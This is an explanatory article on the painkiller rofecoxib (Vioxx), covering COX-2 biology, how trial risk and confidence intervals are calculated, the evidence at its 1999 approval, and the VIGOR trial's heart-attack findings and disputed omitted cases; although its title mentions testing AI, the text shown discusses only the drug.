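# Rofecoxib (Vioxx): a heart risk that short trials did not reveal, and what it means for testing AI

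## What was rofecoxib, and how is a drug's risk measured?

Rofecoxib was a painkiller that the American drug company Merck sold from 1999 to 2004, mostly under the name Vioxx. Doctors prescribed it mainly for arthritis. It was a nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID), like ibuprofen, naproxen and diclofenac, and its appeal was that it was expected to damage the stomach less than other NSAIDs. Merck withdrew it worldwide after a three-year trial in which patients on the drug had heart attacks and strokes at roughly twice the rate of patients on a placebo (a dummy pill).

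On the day of the withdrawal, NPR (2004) reported Merck's estimate that more than 84 million people had used Vioxx and 2 million were still using it. Merck (2004) put the drug's worldwide sales in 2003 at $2.5 billion. In *Failing the Public Health* (2004), the cardiologist Eric Topol called the withdrawal the largest of any prescription drug in history.

### Sparing the stomach

NSAIDs block cyclooxygenase (COX), an enzyme the body uses to make local chemical signals called prostaglandins. Some prostaglandins promote inflammation and make nerve endings more sensitive to pain, while others maintain the lining that protects the stomach from its own acid. COX has two forms. COX-1 makes the prostaglandins that protect the stomach, and COX-2 makes most of those involved in pain and inflammation. Older NSAIDs block both forms, so they relieve pain and inflammation but also weaken the stomach lining.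 This can lead to an ulcer, which can bleed or break through the stomach wall.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) label for the drug, *VIOXX (rofecoxib tablets and oral suspension)*, reports that ulcers, serious bleeding or perforation occur in about 1% of patients who take NSAIDs for three to six months and in 2% to 4% of those who take them for a year. Only one in five patients who have a serious event like this has symptoms beforehand.

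A drug that blocked COX-2 but not COX-1 ought therefore to relieve pain and spare the stomach. Elliott and Chan made this case to doctors in *Rofecoxib Tablets and Oral Suspension* when rofecoxib was approved. At normal doses, rofecoxib blocks COX-2 but not COX-1. Early studies supported the idea. In one American trial, doctors used an endoscope, a thin camera, to examine the stomachs of arthritis patients. Within 12 weeks they had found ulcers at least 3 millimetres wide in about 4% of patients on 25 mg of rofecoxib a day, compared with 28% on a high dose of ibuprofen and 10% on placebo. Such ulcers often cause no symptoms, so the trial measured a stand-in for the harm that doctors cared about.

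Rofecoxib relieved pain about as well as ibuprofen or diclofenac. The argument for using it instead was that it would do less damage to the stomach. COX-1 also acts in platelets, the blood cells that start a clot, so a drug that leaves COX-1 alone does not hinder clotting as aspirin does. This difference later became central to the debate about rofecoxib's heart risk.

### Doses and dates

For osteoarthritis, the wear-related form of the disease, patients started on 12.5 mg once a day and could go up to 25 mg, the maximum for long-term use. The 50 mg dose was for acute pain, such as pain after surgery. The FDA label says that nobody had studied this use beyond five days, and it advises against taking 50 mg daily over the long term. The two best-known trials used different doses, which matters when interpreting their results.

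The main events were these:

- 20 May 1999: the FDA approves Vioxx for osteoarthritis, acute pain and menstrual pain, as the FDA's *Drug Approvals for May 1999* (1999) records.
- 2000: Merck releases the first results of VIGOR, a trial that compared 50 mg of rofecoxib with naproxen in 8,076 patients, in March. The *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes them in November. Patients on rofecoxib had fewer serious ulcers and more heart attacks.
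- April 2002: Merck adds a caution about heart attacks and strokes to the label. On 11 April the FDA also approves the drug for rheumatoid arthritis, in which the immune system attacks the joints.
- 30 September 2004: Merck withdraws the drug because of APPROVe, a trial that compared 25 mg with placebo in people who had had growths in the bowel.

Merck never brought Vioxx back to the market. The FDA (2022) formally ended the drug's approval at the company's request on 13 September 2022, 18 years after sales stopped.

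### Counting harm in an invented trial

Suppose 2,000 people with arthritis join a trial. Researchers randomly assign 1,000 of them to a new drug and 1,000 to placebo, and everyone stays in the trial for a year. Ten people in the placebo group and 20 in the drug group have a heart attack.

A patient-year is one patient observed for one year, or two patients observed for six months each. Each group has therefore contributed 1,000 patient-years. The placebo group's rate, 10 heart attacks per 1,000 patient-years, is the background rate, which is how often the event happens in comparable people who don't take the drug. The drug group's rate is 20 per 1,000 patient-years.

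Dividing one rate by the other gives the relative risk, 20/10 = 2. Subtracting gives the excess risk, 10 per 1,000 patient-years, or one additional heart attack for every 100 people who take the drug for a year. The relative risk alone can make the added harm seem larger or smaller than it is. Among young adults with a background rate of 1 per 10,000 patient-years, the same doubling would add only one heart attack per 10,000 patient-years. According to the FDA label, NSAIDs seem to raise the risk by a similar proportion in people with and without heart disease, but people with heart disease suffer more additional events because they start from a higher rate.

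The invented trial could measure the background rate only because it had a placebo group. The FDA's *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995), a guideline that American, European and Japanese regulators adopted jointly, warns that a trial against another active drug cannot measure that rate directly. If the other drug prevents or causes heart attacks, the ratio reflects the effects of both drugs. VIGOR had this problem because it compared rofecoxib with naproxen instead of a placebo.

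Counts as small as ten and twenty can vary a lot by chance. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data. For uncommon events, they can approximate the interval by taking the natural logarithm of the relative risk, adding and subtracting 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b), where a and b are the numbers of events in the two groups, and converting the two results back from logarithms. Here the square root is √(1/20 + 1/10), or about 0.39, and the interval runs from 0.94 to 4.3. This is a 95% interval, meaning that if researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true relative risk.

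A relative risk of 1 means that the drug does not change the risk. This interval includes 1, so by the usual convention the result is not "statistically significant", even though twice as many people on the drug had heart attacks. That does not show the drug is safe, because by this calculation the data fit a fourfold risk exactly as well as they fit no added risk.

Most of the dispute over rofecoxib is about the timing of its risk, which this section has not yet covered. The hazard is the event rate at a given moment among people who have not yet had the event. A drug can raise the hazard from the first dose, only after months of use, or only for a while, and a yearly total doesn't show which of these happened.

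Researchers usually plot a drug's risk over time as a Kaplan–Meier curve, which shows the estimated share of patients who have had an event by each point in time. The method accounts for patients who drop out, or who join late and have less time in the trial. Suppose 1,000 patients are under observation when the first heart attack occurs. The estimated share without a heart attack falls to 999/1,000. If 199 other patients then leave, 800 remain when the second heart attack occurs, and the share falls to 999/1,000 × 799/800. The estimated risk is now 0.225%, whereas dividing the two heart attacks by the original 1,000 patients would give 0.2%. The gap can be much wider in a real trial. In VIGOR, 56 of the 4,047 rofecoxib patients (1.4%) had serious ulcers or bleeds, but the Kaplan–Meier estimate at ten and a half months was 1.8% because many patients had left observation before then.

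The steeper the curve, the higher the hazard at that time. The curve is least reliable near its right-hand end, because few patients remain and each event lifts it by a large step.

### Late harm, and harm that is slow to show

Suppose the invented trial now runs for three years and tests two drugs. One doubles the hazard of a heart attack from the first day, while the other has no effect for 18 months and then triples the hazard. The table shows the expected number of heart attacks per 1,000 patients, ignoring dropouts and the small number of people no longer counted because they have already had a heart attack.

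| Months since the start | Placebo | Drug harmful from day one | 95% interval for its relative risk | Drug harmful after month 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 10 | 0.7 to 5.9 | 5 |
| 12 | 10 | 20 | 0.9 to 4.3 | 10 |
| 18 | 15 | 30 | 1.1 to 3.7 | 15 |
| 24 | 20 | 40 | 1.2 to 3.4 | 30 |
| 36 | 30 | 60 | 1.3 to 3.1 | 60 |

At three years, both drugs have the same totals, 60 heart attacks against 30, which is a relative risk of 2. They differ in when the harm occurs. The drug that acts late does delayed harm, meaning the hazard does not rise until exposure has lasted some time. The other drug does harm throughout, but it takes time for enough heart attacks to occur to distinguish that harm from chance.

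The two are easy to confuse. For the drug that is harmful from day one, the interval still includes 1 at month 12 but no longer does at month 18, because more heart attacks have been counted by then, not because the drug has changed. A reader who saw "no significant difference" in the first report and a significant one in the second might wrongly conclude that the danger begins after a year. Real counts also vary by chance around the expected ones. In about one such trial in eight, the drug group would by chance have no more heart attacks than the placebo group at six months, and the two curves would stay close together for a while even though the hazards differed from the start.

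Researchers can detect early harm in a short trial by enrolling more people. To detect delayed harm, they need some patients to take the drug long enough for the harm to appear, however many they enrol. Observing 12,000 patients for one month each also gives 1,000 patient-years, but it provides no data on month 19.

Regulators knew of both problems before they reviewed rofecoxib. Under the 1995 guideline *ICH E1 Population exposure*, which the European Medicines Agency still lists as current, a company seeking approval for a drug for long-term use would ordinarily test it on about 1,500 people, treating 300 to 600 of them for six months and 100 for a year. The reasoning was that most side effects first appear within the first few months. If none of the 100 suffers a given serious harm, its true one-year rate is probably no higher than 3%, because at 3% the chance of seeing no cases is 0.97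 to the power of 100, or about 5%. This helps little with heart attacks, which also happen without the drug. At the invented rates, 100 patients would have one heart attack in a year without the drug and two with it.

Merck tested rofecoxib on more people than that minimum, but the FDA guideline describes situations in which the usual numbers may not be enough. It calls for data from more patients or over a longer period when there is reason to fear harms that develop late. If a drug may "add to an already significant background rate" of illness or death, the guideline calls for enough patients to detect an increase of a specified size.

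Sources disagree about which of these descriptions fits rofecoxib. On the day it withdrew the drug, Merck described an increased risk "beginning after 18 months of treatment", which would be delayed harm. But the FDA label, as revised in 2016, includes a general warning for NSAIDs that the risk of heart attack and stroke "may occur early in treatment".

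## What was known about the heart when the drug was approved?

Before the FDA approved rofecoxib, experiments on volunteers had given Merck and the agency reason to think the drug might promote blood clots. The trials in patients were too small and too short to show whether the drug caused heart attacks.

### The prostacyclin hypothesis

Two of the chemical signals that COX enzymes produce have opposite effects on blood vessels. Platelets use COX-1 to make thromboxane, which narrows vessels and makes platelets stick together. Prostacyclin, which the body makes largely through COX-2, widens vessels and keeps platelets from clumping. People need some clotting to seal a cut, but a clot that blocks an artery can cause a heart attack or a stroke.

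Aspirin shifts the balance away from clotting. It permanently disables COX-1 in platelets, which have no nucleus and so cannot make more, and even a low daily dose stops nearly all their thromboxane production. Older NSAIDs block COX-1 temporarily and also block COX-2, so they reduce both thromboxane and prostacyclin. A drug that blocks only COX-2 reduces prostacyclin but not thromboxane, which in theory shifts the balance towards clotting.

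The human evidence came from the pharmacologist Garret FitzGerald's group at the University of Pennsylvania. In *Effects of specific inhibition of cyclooxygenase-2 on sodium balance, hemodynamics, and vasoactive eicosanoids*, Catella-Lawson, McAdam and colleagues (1999) randomly assigned 36 healthy older adults to placebo, 50 mg of rofecoxib, or the older NSAID indomethacin. They were mainly studying the kidneys, but they also measured a breakdown product of prostacyclin in the urine. Both drugs lowered it, but only indomethacin reduced the platelets' thromboxane.

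*Systemic Biosynthesis of Prostacyclin by Cyclooxygenase (COX)-2* (McAdam, Catella-Lawson and colleagues, 1999) reports a similar experiment with celecoxib, another COX-2 inhibitor. In one test of the volunteers' blood, ibuprofen reduced platelet clumping by 83% and celecoxib by 12%. Celecoxib too lowered the prostacyclin product in urine. Merck later described both experiments in a briefing document for FDA advisers, *Rofecoxib FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* (2005). Merck wrote that the prostacyclin product fell by 50% to 70%, about the same with COX-2 inhibitors as with older NSAIDs, and that the company had included the rofecoxib results in its 1998 application for approval.

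These experiments did not prove that the drug caused clots. Urine reflects prostacyclin from the whole body, including the lungs, so the volunteers' samples could not show whether the missing prostacyclin came from the lining of the arteries, where it would matter for clotting. Cells from that lining contain plenty of COX-1, and in the laboratory they had made COX-2 only under certain conditions, such as when fluid flowed over them. Merck's later studies in rabbits and dogs suggested that arteries make prostacyclin through COX-1, in which case rofecoxib would barely affect it there. Merck had an obvious interest in that answer, but the question was legitimate, and the company still considered it open in 2005.

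A rival idea was that some older NSAIDs protect the heart as aspirin does, by making platelets less likely to clump together. If so, patients on rofecoxib would have more heart attacks than patients on one of those drugs, but no more than patients on placebo. Other researchers had found COX-2 in the fatty plaques that build up in artery walls and proposed that it helps plaques to rupture. In that case, blocking COX-2 might prevent heart attacks.

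The epidemiologist Bruce Psaty (2004) told the US Senate that in November 1996 Merck's scientists expected more heart disease among patients on Vioxx than among patients on an aspirin-like drug. That difference could arise simply because Vioxx lacks aspirin's protective effect. By April 1998, according to Psaty, the scientists also knew that COX-2 inhibitors reduce prostacyclin, which made it reasonable to suspect that Vioxx was harmful compared with placebo as well.

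### How soon would the harm begin?

If rofecoxib promotes clotting directly by lowering prostacyclin, the risk of harm should rise as soon as prostacyclin falls, within days of the first dose, and should drop soon after the last dose.

Later evidence shows that COX-2 inhibitors can cause harm within weeks in some patients. *COX-2 Inhibitors* (Drazen, 2005), an editorial in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, describes a trial of two related drugs, parecoxib and valdecoxib, in people who had just had heart bypass surgery. Patients who took them for ten days had more heart attacks, strokes and similar events within 30 days. These patients were at unusually high risk of clots, so the result doesn't establish how quickly rofecoxib harms someone with a sore knee. *Cyclo-Oxygenase (COX) Inhibitors and Cardiovascular Risk* (Khan, Andrews and Chin-Dusting, 2019) cites a study of older adults that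 linked as little as seven days of rofecoxib to a higher risk of heart attack. That study was observational, and people who start a painkiller may already be ill in ways that raise their risk.

Rofecoxib could also harm the heart more slowly, by raising blood pressure. COX-2 helps the kidneys remove salt, so blocking it can make the body retain salt and water. In Merck's six-week trials, average systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) rose by 1.1 to 5.1 mm Hg, with larger increases at higher doses. Older NSAIDs such as ibuprofen also raise blood pressure, so this harm could appear in a comparison with placebo but almost disappear in a comparison with ibuprofen.

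The slowest route is the growth of plaque, which would take months or years. Khan and colleagues describe experiments in which mice without the prostacyclin receptor developed worse arterial disease, and others in which blocking the thromboxane receptor slowed plaque formation. A drug that lowers prostacyclin might do some of the same damage in people.

Only one of these routes, plaque growth, would by itself produce delayed harm. Direct clotting had the most human evidence in 1999, and it implies a risk from the first days. The routes could also work together, causing a modest early increase in risk that grows as plaque builds up. Nothing known at the time gave a strong reason to expect 18 months without any added risk.

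### What Merck had tested

Merck applied for approval on 23 November 1998, according to the FDA's approval letter. Sandra Kweder, deputy director of the agency's Office of New Drugs, later told the Senate that the drug received a six-month priority review because it might cause fewer stomach problems than existing drugs.

An FDA medical officer reviewed 58 studies with 5,771 patients, of whom 3,629 took rofecoxib. Psaty, who quoted the review in his testimony, said that most of the patients on rofecoxib took it only briefly. The review counted 371 patients who had taken 12.5 mg for more than a year, 381 who had taken 25 mg for more than a year, and 272 who had taken 50 mg for at least six months. The number treated for more than a year was several times the 100 patients that the international guideline ordinarily called for.

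Most of the evidence on the heart came from eight osteoarthritis trials with about 5,400 patients. *Statistical Reviewer Briefing Document for the Advisory Committee* (Li, 2000), an FDA review, reports that three of the trials lasted six weeks, two lasted six months and three lasted more than a year. Patients often left early or spent only part of a trial in the relevant comparison. Dividing Merck's patient-years by its patient numbers gives an average of about six months on rofecoxib in the comparison with older NSAIDs, and less than three months in the comparison with placebo. The placebo data were probably so limited because it is hard to keep people with painful joints on a dummy pill for long.

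The patients were also healthier than many who would later take the drug. Psaty said that many of the trials excluded people on aspirin, who were often taking it to prevent a heart attack, and that people with heart disease were often left out too. In the eight osteoarthritis trials, 7.7% of rofecoxib patients had a history of symptomatic artery disease. Psaty cited a study of ordinary practice in which 42% of rofecoxib users had a history of major cardiovascular disease. The two figures may not use the same definition, but the gap is wide. Healthier patients have a lower background rate of heart attacks, so each patient-year in a trial provides less evidence about whether the drug raises that rate.

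### Ulcers as a stand-in

Merck's main evidence that rofecoxib was gentler on the stomach than ibuprofen came from two endoscopy trials of 12 to 24 weeks. The trials could be this short because they counted ulcers, which are far more common than bleeding. But in announcing the approval, the FDA (1999) noted that patients with symptomless ulcers often recover without treatment or complications. The agency said larger studies were needed to show whether rofecoxib caused fewer serious complications, and it kept the standard NSAID stomach warning on the label until then. Merck therefore could not make the claim that was the main reason for developing the drug.

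Serious stomach events were rare in the trials. *Merck Vioxx*, a report in the drug-industry newsletter The Pink Sheet, gives the figures that a Merck scientist presented to FDA advisers in April 1999. The 3,357 patients on rofecoxib had 17 bleeds, eight of them unconfirmed, and one blockage of the stomach outlet. Doctors reported serious thrombotic events in 34 patients, apparently from the same group. We would need the rates in the comparison groups to estimate how many of those 34 would have had such events without the drug.

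The FDA's announcement mentioned possible kidney damage and noted that Vioxx, unlike many NSAIDs, does not interfere with platelets. It related this difference to bleeding risk and did not mention heart attacks.

### The clotting events

In the six-week trials, 12 of 1,631 patients on at least 12.5 mg of rofecoxib had a cardiovascular event, compared with 1 of 412 on placebo. The FDA's medical officer wrote that clotting events were more frequent on the drug, but that there was too little data to tell whether it raised the risk: "A larger database will be needed to answer this and other safety comparison questions." The Pink Sheet's *Vioxx Cardiovascular Safety Raised Concerns During Original NDA Review* reports that the reviewers had trouble drawing conclusions from so few events at varying doses and lengths of treatment.

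Merck's analysis of the eight osteoarthritis trials looked more reassuring. The table shows its figures alongside those from the FDA review. The interval in the top row comes from the approximate formula for uncommon events, which is crude when one group has only one event.

| Comparison | Events on rofecoxib | Events in the other group | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo, six-week trials (FDA review) | 12 in 1,631 patients | 1 in 412 patients | 3.0 (0.4 to 23) |
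| Placebo, osteoarthritis trials (Merck) | 14 in 516 patient-years | 4 in 156 patient-years | 1.06 (0.34 to 3.23) |
| Older NSAIDs, osteoarthritis trials (Merck) | 34 in 1,657 patient-years | 16 in 706 patient-years | 0.92 (0.50 to 1.67) |

The threefold difference in the six-week trials is weak evidence. If rofecoxib had no effect, the placebo group would still have had at most one of the 13 events about 23% of the time. Merck's comparison with placebo covers a somewhat different set of trials and may count events differently. It includes only two more events on rofecoxib and three more on placebo, but its relative risk is about 1 instead of 3.

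That lower figure is just as uncertain. Suppose the true background rate was half the rate in Merck's placebo group. Researchers would then expect two events in that group instead of the four that occurred, but chance would produce four or more about one time in seven. They would also expect about seven events among the rofecoxib patients if the drug were harmless, and there were 14. So the same data could come from a harmless drug, or from one that doubled the risk in a trial where the placebo group had more events than expected by chance. There were even fewer heart attacks, with three on rofecoxib and two on placebo.

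The comparison with older NSAIDs, mainly ibuprofen and diclofenac, had more events, and its interval excludes a doubling of risk relative to them. This was the best evidence in rofecoxib's favour, but the older drugs might raise the risk themselves. Khan and colleagues cite later research that links every traditional NSAID studied to heart attacks.

### Was approval reasonable in May 1999?

The case for approval was fairly strong. Rofecoxib relieved pain, and the drugs it would replace were known to cause bleeding ulcers. Endoscopy results suggested that it did less damage to the stomach. The worry about clotting rested on a urine test result that had more than one possible explanation, and Merck's trials found similar rates of thrombotic events on rofecoxib, placebo and older NSAIDs. The FDA's outside advisers met on 20 April 1999 and, according to Merck, concluded that the benefits outweighed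 the risks. Merck had already responded to the worry about clotting in the second half of 1998, when it arranged for independent specialists to review possible clotting events in all its future trials of COX-2 inhibitors without knowing which drug a patient had taken. It planned to pool the results because a single trial would probably have too few events.

The case for a heart-outcome trial rests on the size of the possible harm. Arthritis patients are often old, many already have a high risk of heart attack, and they may take a painkiller for years, so even a modest increase in relative risk would mean many additional heart attacks. Psaty argued that drugs of this kind need large, long trials early on, typically with thousands of patients over several years. He cited the precedent of clofibrate, a cholesterol drug that reduced heart attacks in a trial but increased deaths. After that, the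 FDA insisted on large, long trials of newer cholesterol drugs such as the statins.

Psaty was writing after the withdrawal, when the right choice was easier to see. The record from 1998 shows that Merck had already sent the prostacyclin results to the FDA and set up its review panels, partly because of the clotting hypothesis. Drazen, also writing after the withdrawal, was therefore too generous in thinking that few people had anticipated the harm and that nobody foresaw it when the large stomach trials began. But nobody had good evidence about whether the hypothesis was true.

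There was also a practical objection to a placebo-controlled trial. Kweder said that patients with rheumatoid arthritis would have found a placebo intolerable and left the study. Merck could instead have compared rofecoxib with an older NSAID, though the answer would have been less clear, or tested it against placebo in people who did not need a painkiller. Merck later ran placebo trials in such people, but to find out whether rofecoxib could treat or prevent other diseases.

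Kweder told the Senate in 2004 that the original data, from roughly 5,000 people taking the drug, showed no added risk of heart attacks or strokes. The medical officer counted fewer patients on the drug, 3,629, and the rest of the statement is true only in a narrow sense, because the data also could not rule out a doubling of risk compared with placebo. Approving the drug was defensible on the evidence available in May 1999, but there was no good reason to treat the heart question as answered. The FDA could have approved rofecoxib and still pressed for a trial designed to answer it. According to Drazen, no such trial began, and one launched urgently in 1999 could have prevented substantial illness and perhaps many deaths. The large trial already under way at approval was VIGOR, which Merck had started in January 1999 to find out whether rofecoxib prevented serious stomach complications.

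## What did the VIGOR trial show, and why did it not settle the question?

In VIGOR, patients on 50 mg of rofecoxib had about half as many serious stomach problems as patients on naproxen, and about five times as many heart attacks. The trial had no placebo group, so the heart result could mean that rofecoxib caused heart attacks, that naproxen prevented them, or both.

### A trial built around the stomach

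Merck hoped VIGOR would allow it to remove the standard NSAID stomach warning from rofecoxib's label. Bombardier, Laine and colleagues (2000) reported the trial in *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen*. Between January and July 1999, doctors at 301 centres in 22 countries enrolled 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. They randomly assigned 4,047 to 50 mg of rofecoxib once a day and 4,029 to 500 mg of naproxen twice a day. The rofecoxib dose was twice the maximum for long-term use, and the naproxen dose was standard.

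The main outcome was a confirmed perforation, blockage, bleed or symptomatic ulcer in the stomach or upper gut. According to Li, the trial was to continue until at least 120 patients had such an event and at least 40 had a complicated one, meaning a perforation, a blockage or severe bleeding. Merck had first planned to stop at 95 events, but the FDA cared more about the complicated ones, which turned out to be a minority. The trial followed half the patients for nine months or more, and none for longer than 13 months.

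VIGOR's size and length were set without regard to heart attacks. The plan did not include a separate analysis of them, because Merck intended to pool clotting events from many trials. The safety monitoring board, an independent panel that watches for harm during a trial, asked for a separate analysis. The trial excluded people who had had a heart attack or bypass surgery in the past year. It also excluded people who needed aspirin, because aspirin would have made it harder to compare the drugs' effects on the stomach.

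The table combines figures from Li, Merck's 2001 briefing for the FDA's outside advisers (*FDA Advisory Committee Background Information*), and *Expression of Concern* (2005) by Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The intervals for strokes and deaths come from the approximate formula for uncommon events.

| Patients with the event | Rofecoxib | Naproxen | Relative risk, rofecoxib against naproxen (95% interval) |
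|---|---|---|---|
| Any confirmed stomach event | 56 | 121 | 0.46 (0.33 to 0.64) |
| Complicated stomach event | 16 | 37 | 0.43 (0.24 to 0.78) |
| Heart attack, as published | 17 | 4 | 4.25 (1.39 to 17.37) |
| Heart attack, all cases | 20 | 4 | 5.00 (1.68 to 20.13) |
| Ischemic stroke | 9 | 8 | 1.1 (0.4 to 2.9) |
| Any confirmed thrombotic event | 45 | 19 | 2.37 (1.39 to 4.06) |
| Any serious adverse event | 378 | 315 | 1.21 (1.04 to 1.40) |
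| Death from any cause | 22 | 15 | 1.5 (0.8 to 2.8) |

Rofecoxib did protect the stomach. Bombardier and colleagues calculated that treating 41 patients with it instead of naproxen for a year would prevent one stomach event. Preventing one complicated event would require treating about 130 patients. But there was also one extra heart attack for about every 170 patients treated for a year. Serious adverse events of all kinds, roughly those that kill, endanger life or put someone in hospital, were more common on rofecoxib, even though the count includes the bleeds that naproxen caused.

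This comparison was hard to make from the published paper. The paper reported the stomach results as rofecoxib's risk relative to naproxen's, but it reversed the ratio for heart attacks, reporting a relative risk of 0.2 for naproxen. It also gave the heart attack rates only as percentages, 0.4% for rofecoxib and 0.1% for naproxen, without the number of heart attacks. Berman (2021) objects in the law-journal article *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration* that the reversed ratio made the danger harder to see. The ratio was correct, but it presented the finding as a benefit of naproxen.

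### When did the difference appear?

Merck's analysis found that the relative risk of a thrombotic event stayed constant over the trial, but Berman sees the rofecoxib curve steepen after three or four months and again at eight. The change at eight months deserves little weight because few patients remained by then. In the stomach analysis, the number of rofecoxib patients still under observation fell from 2,806 at eight months to 1,073 at ten.

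On either interpretation, the difference between the groups appeared well within the trial's 13 months. If rofecoxib was responsible, its harm at 50 mg appeared before month 18.

### Only four heart attacks on naproxen

Chance is a poor explanation for the difference. If the two drugs carried equal risk, each of the 24 heart attacks would have been about equally likely to occur in either group. A split of 20 to 4 or more uneven, in either direction, would then happen about once in 650 trials.

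The size of the difference is much less certain. The width of the confidence interval depends on 1/20 + 1/4, or 0.30, and the four heart attacks on naproxen contribute 0.25 of that. A count of four is compatible with a true average of about 1 to 10. The relative risk would have been 3.3 with two more heart attacks on naproxen and 10 with two fewer.

The formula gives an approximate interval of 1.7 to 15. Curfman and colleagues used an exact method, which is better for small counts, and got 1.68 to 20.13. Adding more patients to the rofecoxib group alone would have narrowed the interval only a little, because even if researchers had known that group's rate perfectly, the approximate interval would still have run from 1.9 to 13. So the trial gave strong evidence of a difference but did not show whether it was less than twofold or more than tenfold.

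### Did naproxen protect the heart?

Merck's explanation was that naproxen had acted like aspirin. It rested on three claims.

The first was that naproxen suppresses platelet clumping all day. Merck had given several painkillers to healthy volunteers for six days. Averaged over the time between doses, naproxen reduced the platelets' thromboxane by 95%, ibuprofen by 87% and diclofenac by 50%. Ibuprofen's effect faded before the next dose, but naproxen still reduced clumping by 93% twelve hours after a dose, about as much as low-dose aspirin did in another Merck study. Only eight volunteers took naproxen, but VIGOR also supported the claim, since nosebleeds were 3.5 times as common on naproxen as on rofecoxib.

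Merck also claimed that this effect on platelets prevents heart attacks. The company cited a trial in which another older NSAID, flurbiprofen, cut repeat heart attacks by 70% compared with placebo over six months. Merck acknowledged that no such study of naproxen existed.

The third was that rofecoxib does no harm by itself. Besides the osteoarthritis trials, Merck had early data from two unfinished trials in older people with memory problems or early Alzheimer's disease. Thrombotic events occurred in 32 patients on 25 mg of rofecoxib and 40 on placebo, a relative risk of 0.85 (0.53 to 1.35). There were 9 heart attacks on rofecoxib and 12 on placebo. Merck also compared the rates of thrombotic events that doctors had reported in different trials. In the osteoarthritis trials, there were 2.05 events per 100 patient-years on rofecoxib and 2.27 on older NSAIDs. In VIGOR, there were 2.37 on rofecoxib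 but only 1.19 on naproxen, which made naproxen look like the exception.

The Alzheimer's data were the strongest part of this case because they came from a direct comparison with placebo. But the dose was half of VIGOR's, so they could not show that 50 mg was safe. The comparison between trials was weaker evidence. VIGOR's patients were about five years younger than the osteoarthritis patients and more often women, which should have lowered their risk, but rheumatoid arthritis itself raises the risk of heart disease. A similar rate in such different groups does not show that rofecoxib added no risk, and Merck itself advised caution about this comparison.

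VIGOR could not show how much of the difference in heart attacks came from naproxen protecting the heart. Let R be the relative risk of a heart attack on rofecoxib compared with placebo, and N the relative risk on naproxen compared with placebo. VIGOR estimated R/N at 5, and any pair of values with that ratio fits the result equally well.

| If naproxen prevents this share of heart attacks | Rofecoxib's relative risk against placebo, if R/N is 5 | The same, if R/N is at the low end of its interval (1.68) |
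|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 1.7 |
| A quarter | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| Half | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 80% | 1.0 | 0.3 |

For rofecoxib to be harmless, then, naproxen would have had to prevent about 80% of heart attacks. Low-dose aspirin prevents roughly a quarter to a third of them in people at high risk. The cardiologist Steven Nissen made this objection in 2005, as California Healthline's *FDA Advisory Committee Meetings on Safety of COX-2 Inhibitors Begin* reports: "Naproxen would have to be far better than aspirin".

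That objection is strong but not conclusive. At the low end of the interval, naproxen would have to prevent only about 40% of heart attacks, not many more than aspirin does. Merck's explanation therefore required that naproxen protect the heart fairly well and that chance had exaggerated the difference. In 2001 that was possible, but it was also possible that rofecoxib had tripled the risk while naproxen reduced it a little.

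More patients in the same two groups would have narrowed the interval around R/N but would not have shown R and N separately. Merck conceded in its briefing that VIGOR alone could not distinguish the two explanations. Evidence on naproxen from outside the trial was limited. Janet Woodcock, a senior FDA official, said in PBS's *FDA's Dr. Janet Woodcock* that there was "very little evidence" for the theory that naproxen protected the heart. By February 2005, four of seven observational studies had suggested that it did, but the FDA's David Graham thought those four had major flaws, according to Formulary Watch's *FDA advisory committees recommend marketing COX-2 inhibitors*. When Peter Jüni and colleagues pooled such studies, they found only a small protective effect.

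Berman makes a weaker argument, that naproxen cannot have protected the heart because events among patients taking naproxen also increased during the trial. That increase appears on a cumulative curve, which cannot fall however well naproxen works.

Shari Targum, an FDA cardiologist whose review Berman quotes, pointed out that no placebo-controlled trial of naproxen supported Merck's theory. Targum concluded that naproxen was preferable for heart safety whatever the mechanism. A patient choosing between the two drugs did not need to know the cause, because the risk of heart attack was higher on rofecoxib either way. The cause did matter to people choosing between rofecoxib and no NSAID, or between rofecoxib and a drug like diclofenac.

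### The three missing heart attacks

The published paper was based on 17 of the 20 heart attacks in the rofecoxib group. Merck explained in its 2001 briefing that the trial's steering committee had set 10 February 2000 in advance as the cut-off for the main heart analysis. Doctors reported possible clotting events in 11 more patients after that date. Specialists confirmed five of these, including the three heart attacks missing from the paper. Stomach events had a later cut-off.

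Merck sent the additional cases to the FDA on 13 October 2000. The paper appeared on 23 November without them, and the FDA made them public the following February. The journal's editors knew of the cases from then on, but thought they had happened too late to be included in the paper.

In November 2005 a Merck memo dated 5 July 2000 came to light in a lawsuit over the drug. It indicated that at least two authors had known about the three heart attacks four and a half months before publication, and two weeks before they submitted a first revision. Curfman and colleagues published their expression of concern in December, writing that leaving out the heart attacks had made some calculations and conclusions incorrect. They added that someone had deleted other heart data from the manuscript two days before its first submission. In HealthDay's *New England Journal Charges Merck Deleted Vioxx Study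 Data*, Curfman attributes the deletion to a Merck editor.

According to CMAJ, the Canadian Medical Association's journal, Merck replied on 8 December that the three heart attacks fell after the "pre-specified cut-off date" and did not materially change the paper's conclusions. In March 2006 the New England Journal of Medicine printed a letter in which the authors outside Merck defended the study, but the journal reaffirmed its concern. One of those authors, Thomas Schnitzer, said in Pharmaceutical Executive's *Thought Leader* (2006) that the safety monitoring board had chosen the cut-off date for heart events without telling the investigators, and that those outside Merck learned of the three heart attacks only six months after publication. He argued that researchers should not change the rules after a trial, and that a fourfold and a fivefold risk are essentially the same. He also said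 the deleted material was an empty table.

These accounts do not quite agree. Merck said the steering committee chose the date, while Schnitzer said the safety board did. Schnitzer also put the gap between the two cut-offs at about two weeks, but the journal estimated that counting the later events added 383 patient-years to each group. That much follow-up would take almost five weeks even if every patient were still in the trial.

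Schnitzer is right about the arithmetic. Three heart attacks in 383 patient-years is 0.8 per 100, almost the same rate as the 17 in the first 2,315 patient-years. The change in relative risk from 4.25 to 5.0 is trivial compared with the width of the confidence intervals.

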